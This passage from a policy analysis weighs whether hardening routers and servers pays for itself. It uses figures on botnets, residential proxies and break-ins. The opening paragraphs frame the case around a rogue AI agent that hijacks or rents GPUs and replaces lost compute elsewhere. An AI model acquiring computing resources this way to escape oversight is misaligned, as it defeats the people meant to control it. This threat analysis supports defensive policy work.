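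The Dutch result is better than the example of the ten million routers would predict. Thieves took only about one car in 200 each year, and plenty of cars remained unprotected for years, so thieves could have kept stealing as many as before. Many evidently gave up instead. A person who wants a ride home takes a nearby car that is easy to start, and won't search the whole country for one. Some human hackers may be just as easily discouraged.

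An AI agent would probably be more persistent than a car thief, since it can search the whole internet without getting tired or traveling anywhere. It can also identify easy targets more reliably, because a scanner can often read a router's exact model. Dutch thieves had to guess from a car's shape or license plate whether it had an immobilizer, so cars built just before immobilizers became mandatory may have been safer because they looked like protected ones.

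A professional car thief can't make the same profit by buying cars and reselling them, but an agent that can't hijack a GPU may be able to rent one for a dollar or two an hour. Thieves also needed ten years to defeat the immobilizer, while attackers tried to exploit PHP's flaws before the developers had released a fix.

Coverage also matters. Nearly 90 percent of Dutch cars had immobilizers by 2010, compared with about a third of American cars, because a European rule required them in all new cars and the United States had no similar requirement. Owner liability would let each owner decide whether to secure a machine, so its coverage might be closer to the American figure. A security standard for every new router would be more like the European rule.

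The choice of comparison greatly affects s, the share of a loss that an agent makes up elsewhere. Suppose hardening initially removes 12 percent of an agent's compute. If the agent replaces a third of the loss, as the car study would suggest, it ends up 8 percent short. If it replaces 90 percent, which seems more realistic for an agent that can rent GPUs freely, it ends up only 1.2 percent short.

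## Whether hardening pays for itself against today's crime

If hardening leaves a rogue agent only 1.2 percent short of computing power, the AI risk alone may not justify the expense. But criminals hijack routers and servers too, so hardening might be worth the money even if no AI agent ever goes rogue. Policy analysts call such a measure "no-regret". For any machine, the test is:

losses from present-day crime avoided − full cost of hardening > 0

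The test counts the benefit of preventing today's crime, including crimes that people already commit with AI tools, but excludes any benefit from stopping a rogue agent. The full cost of hardening includes everyone's money, time and inconvenience.

Hardening can pass this test while owner liability fails it. Liability adds the cost of lawsuits, legal advice and insurance paperwork, and only some owners respond to it. The average net benefit per owner is:

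r × (B − C) − L

Here r is the share of owners who harden their machines because of the rule, B is the losses this avoids, C is the cost of hardening, and L is the cost of running the rule, per owner. If hardening a router gains society $10 a year but only 5 percent of households respond, the average gain is 50 cents per household. A rule that costs $1 per household to run would then waste money, even though the hardening itself was worthwhile.

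### How much crime depends on hijacked machines

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses reported by victims for 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. It lists $13.9 million of this, or 0.07 percent, under "botnet". That figure is certainly too low, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, and victims often don't know that a botnet was involved. When a thief uses a hijacked TV box to log in to someone's bank account, the victim notices the missing money but doesn't know about the box.

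About two thirds of the losses came from investment scams, business email fraud and fake technical support. These crimes depend mainly on persuading somebody to send money, so securing routers would prevent little of the damage. Hijacked machines are more likely to matter in the crimes below.

| Crime | Losses reported for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Personal data breach | $1,315 million |
| Data breach | $435 million |
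| Account takeover | $360 million |
| Card and check fraud | $283 million |
| Identity theft | $186 million |
| Ransomware | $32 million |
| Malware | $19 million |
| Botnet | $14 million |

These add up to about $2.6 billion, though some account takeovers may also be counted under another type. Nobody has measured how much of this depended on hijacked machines. *The Criminal Infrastructure Hiding in Plain Sight*, from the film industry's trade group, the MPA, offers one clue. It cites the security company Imperva's figure that 21 percent of automated attacks came through residential proxies. If hijacked machines were essential to between 5 and 30 percent of the $2.6 billion, they would have caused $132 million to $793 million in losses, or 0.6 to 3.8 percent of all losses reported to the FBI.

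Actual losses are higher because many victims never file a complaint. The undercount is especially large for ransomware. The FBI says its $32 million figure normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no amount at all. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) cites $814 million in ransom payments for 2024.

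Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime don't help much in judging whether hardening pays for itself. *Economic impact of IoT cyber risk* (2018) lists figures from $300 billion to more than $2 trillion and calls them "rough estimates at best". Almost any security measure would look worthwhile if its cost were compared with $2 trillion.

### Fraud through home connections

The Digital Citizens Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online crime and piracy, estimates that proxy services use at least 20 million American internet connections. It investigated the services with the security firm risk3sixty and published the figure in June while launching a public awareness campaign, so it had a reason to favor a large number. If each connection belonged to a different home, about 15 percent of American households would be involved, including some that joined knowingly.

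The investigators looked at seven proxy providers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 80 percent of the connections were residential and 85 percent had been flagged as probably linked to fraud. A flag doesn't show how much anyone lost, and one dishonest customer can get an address flagged for everybody who uses it.

Dividing the $132 million to $793 million among 20 million connections gives about $7 to $40 each per year. A connection used mainly by criminals does far more damage. SocksEscort, a proxy service that authorities shut down in March 2026, infected home and small-business routers and sold access to them. Its customers took over bank accounts and filed false unemployment claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware and Defrauded Thousands*. The victims included a cryptocurrency customer in New York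 who lost $1 million and a Pennsylvania manufacturer that lost $700,000.

SocksEscort had offered about 369,000 addresses since mid-2020, but in February 2026 it listed about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States. Investigators put worldwide losses at tens of millions of dollars, according to TechNadu's *SocksEscort Cybercrime Proxy Network Taken Down in Operation Lightning*. If that means $20 million to $90 million over about five and a half years, and about 8,000 routers were available throughout, each router accounted for roughly $440 to $2,000 of losses a year.

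The largest known case, the 911 S5 botnet, was worse still. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* attributes $5.9 billion in confirmed losses to 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims made through the botnet's hijacked addresses. The alleged operator earned about $99 million from selling access, so the damage was some 60 times the revenue. But the claims targeted pandemic relief programs that no longer exist, and new routers would not have prevented the hijacking, because the machines were Windows PCs whose users had installed infected VPN programs and pirated software.

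### Flooded websites and costs to owners

The FBI's list has no separate category for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites, blocked more than 8,200 of them an hour in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Aantal kleine DDoS-aanvallen stijgt, grote aanvallen nemen af* (2026), attacks above one terabit per second fell by almost 69 percent from the previous quarter, and Cloudflare tentatively links the drop to police action against four large botnets of household devices. Short attacks below one gigabit per second rose by 208 percent. Removing hijacked devices may therefore prevent the largest attacks but not small ones, which need few machines.

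The cost of these attacks is poorly known. In a survey cited by Krebs on Security (2018), 56 percent of organizations put their losses for the previous year at $10,000 to $100,000, but the company that ran the survey sells protection against such attacks. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) attributes 17.5 percent of companies' cybercrime costs to denial-of-service attacks and another 2.8 percent to botnets. Those figures are old, and not every denial-of-service attack comes from hijacked machines.

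The owners of hijacked devices lose very little. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a 2016 attack on Krebs on Security cost the owners of the 24,000 devices involved $323,974 in extra electricity and internet traffic, or $13.50 per device. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) describes that amount as small enough to pass unnoticed. A household with unlimited data would pay even less.

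Some owners suffer in other ways. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, from this week in security, warns that websites may flag their connection as suspicious, their internet provider may cut them off, and the FBI may visit. An intruder can also reach other devices in the home. These problems are rare or hard to price, but they could cost a family far more than $13.50.

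### More break-ins in late 2026

Losses in 2025 may understate what hardening would save now. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, shows 166 reports of data leaks caused by unauthorized access in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in those 16 days was about five times September's.

The count of people affected by the leaks since April is about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because it includes many people more than once. Companies had filed only 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the attacks to AI tools.

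The number of break-ins may have risen less than the number of reports. When someone breaks into a contractor that holds a company's customer data, both the contractor and the company may report the leak, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients could produce dozens of reports. On the other hand, the figures leave out banks and telecom companies.

On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organizations worldwide, including governments and police forces. It did not name the agencies or say how much damage the attackers had done (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Neither the warning nor the Japanese data shows how often attackers worked through other people's hijacked machines, but both strengthen the case for securing company servers, since good practice still stops nearly every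 AI-assisted attack that Britain's NCSC has seen.

### What hardening costs

No official figures exist for the full cost of hardening a household device, so the amounts here are assumptions. A basic new router costs $50 to $120. Choosing it, installing it and reconnecting everything might take one to three hours of the owner's time, worth $20 to $60. Disposal of the old one might add $2 to $10. The total is $72 to $190, or about $10 to $27 a year if the new router lasts seven years. Spreading the cost over those years is fair because buying a router now also postpones the next purchase.

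Advice to replace routers too early can make replacement much more expensive. The Digital Citizens Alliance urges people to replace routers older than three to five years, though Infosecurity Magazine says the group's full report advises five to seven. At $105 per replacement, a family would spend $26 a year if it replaced its router every four years and $15 if it did so every seven. Many of the discarded routers would still be receiving updates. Replacing 10 million routers early would also create 5,000 metric tons of electronic waste, if each weighs half a kilogram.

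Longer support avoids the waste, but its cost per router rises as people retire the model. If a manufacturer spends $500,000 a year on updates, supporting each router costs 50 cents a year when a million are in use and $25 when only 20,000 are left. If a replacement costs $15 a year, support is cheaper until about 33,000 routers remain.

Some hardening also takes away things people use. Disconnecting a suspicious TV box may end a family's access to its channels, and turning off remote access may stop someone from checking a camera while traveling. The burden would be heavier for poorer households. A $105 replacement is about 0.5 percent of a $20,000 income but about 0.05 percent of a $200,000 one. A ban on old equipment would also remove the cheapest secondhand routers from the market.

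Forced updates and remote disconnection also carry risks. A faulty update that disabled one router in a thousand would cost little on average, but the affected families would lose their connection through no fault of their own. An update that disabled a million routers at once could cost more than $100 million to fix. An intruder who controlled the update system could infect them all. Disconnection can interrupt emergency calls, medical monitoring or somebody's work, so a provider would need to keep essential services running and let customers appeal quickly.

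### The break-even point for a router and a server

For an unsupported router, the break-even point is the share of the year that the old router would otherwise have to spend infected:

break-even share = yearly cost of replacement / (yearly damage while infected × share of damage that disappears)

The damage figures come from SocksEscort. The last term accounts for criminals switching to another device. It ranges from two thirds, as in the Dutch car study, to a tenth, for an agent that easily finds substitutes. The calculation assumes that the new router never gets infected, which slightly favors replacement.

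For a maintained server, the break-even point is the number of percentage points by which maintenance must lower the yearly chance of a break-in to pay for itself. The costs assume 20 to 100 hours of staff time at $100 an hour and up to $2,000 for testing and downtime. The lowest loss, $110,000, is the average for data breach complaints to the FBI. The highest, $4.44 million, is IBM's 2025 average, as cited in the honeynet paper. The middle figures are assumptions.

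| Machine and case | Yearly cost | Damage | Share that disappears | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, favorable | $10 | $2,000 a year | 67% | Infected 0.75% of the time |
| Router, middle | $15 | $1,000 a year | 50% | Infected 3% of the time |
| Router, unfavorable | $27 | $440 a year | 10% | Infected 61% of the time |
| Server, favorable | $2,000 | $4.44 million per break-in | 67% | 0.07 points |
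| Server, middle | $5,000 | $500,000 per break-in | 50% | 2 points |
| Server, unfavorable | $12,000 | $110,000 per break-in | 10% | Never breaks even |

Replacing every unsupported router probably would not pay for itself. If the United States has 10 million of them, the 2,500 American routers in SocksEscort were 0.025 percent of the total. Ten botnets of that size would raise the infected share to 0.25 percent, a third of what even the favorable case requires. The 20 million proxy connections don't change this conclusion, because a new router would not remove proxy software from a TV or phone.

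Replacement makes more sense when it is limited to the models being infected. If all 2,500 infected routers belonged to models with 100,000 units still in use, 2.5 percent of those units would be infected, which is close to the middle break-even point. Replacing a router that would otherwise stay infected all year pays for itself in every case. Cheaper fixes break even at lower infection rates. If an internet provider can remotely turn off a dangerous setting for 50 cents a year per router, the middle break-even point drops to 0.1 percent.

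Maintaining a server will often pay for itself. The FBI calls prompt patching one of the most "cost-effective steps" an organization can take, though it gives no calculation. The return depends on what the server holds and how exposed it is. A machine that holds little valuable data and sits behind a good firewall may not justify 100 hours of work a year. Putting a login in front of an open GPU server might take five hours, or $500, and with the middle figures it would pay for itself within a year if it lowered the chance of a break-in by 0.2 percentage points.

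### Private and social benefit

If an old router spent 1 percent of its time infected, replacing it would save society $5 a year, using the middle estimates. If it also had a 1 percent yearly chance of being used in an attack like the one Berkeley studied, replacing it would save its owner about 14 cents a year. So even household measures that pass the no-regret test probably won't happen unless an internet provider, a manufacturer or a government pays for them.

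A company benefits from preventing a break-in on its own server even if the intruder moves on to another company, so its incentive, unlike society's, doesn't depend on how much of the damage is prevented overall. On the middle figures, maintenance pays for the company if it lowers the chance of a break-in by 1 percentage point, but for society only at 2 points. In the unfavorable case, a reduction of 11 points would be enough for the company, while society would never recover the cost. The calculation for society leaves out harm to outsiders whom an intruder attacks from the server. Including that harm would make maintenance more worthwhile for society.

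### Objections

**Crime would move elsewhere.** Schneier on Security's *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (2016) suggests making manufacturers liable but concedes that this would be a domestic solution to an international problem, because attackers can build a botnet from devices in Asia as easily as from American ones. The objection is serious for denial-of-service attacks, since the traffic can come from anywhere, but weaker for frauds that need a local address, such as false unemployment claims.

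**Money for hardening would do more good elsewhere.** In 2025, the FBI and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in 3,900 reported cases. The FBI also saved 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency scams an estimated $226 million by warning them. Better checks by the target can work even when the attacker uses a convincing home internet address. 911 S5's customers placed $5.5 million in fraudulent orders with an online store for the American military, but fraud detection and investigators limited the loss to about $254,000.

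This is a good argument against replacing millions of ordinary routers, since a measure can pass the no-regret test without being the best use of a budget. It is weaker against the cheapest hardening. Replacing all 2,500 of SocksEscort's American routers would have cost about $260,000 at $105 each, well under half of what the Pennsylvania manufacturer lost. Finding them would have added to the cost. The FBI doesn't report what its own programs cost, so nobody can yet compare the savings per dollar.

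**A "no-regret" measure can still leave some people worse off.** The test adds up gains and losses across society, so a measure can pass even if poor families buy new routers and banks keep most of the savings. Those families might reasonably regret it. A government could give vouchers to households whose routers are infected, or require internet providers to replace the unsupported routers they own. Providers would probably recover some of the cost through higher bills, but they would spread it over all their customers instead of charging $105 to each family that needs a new router.
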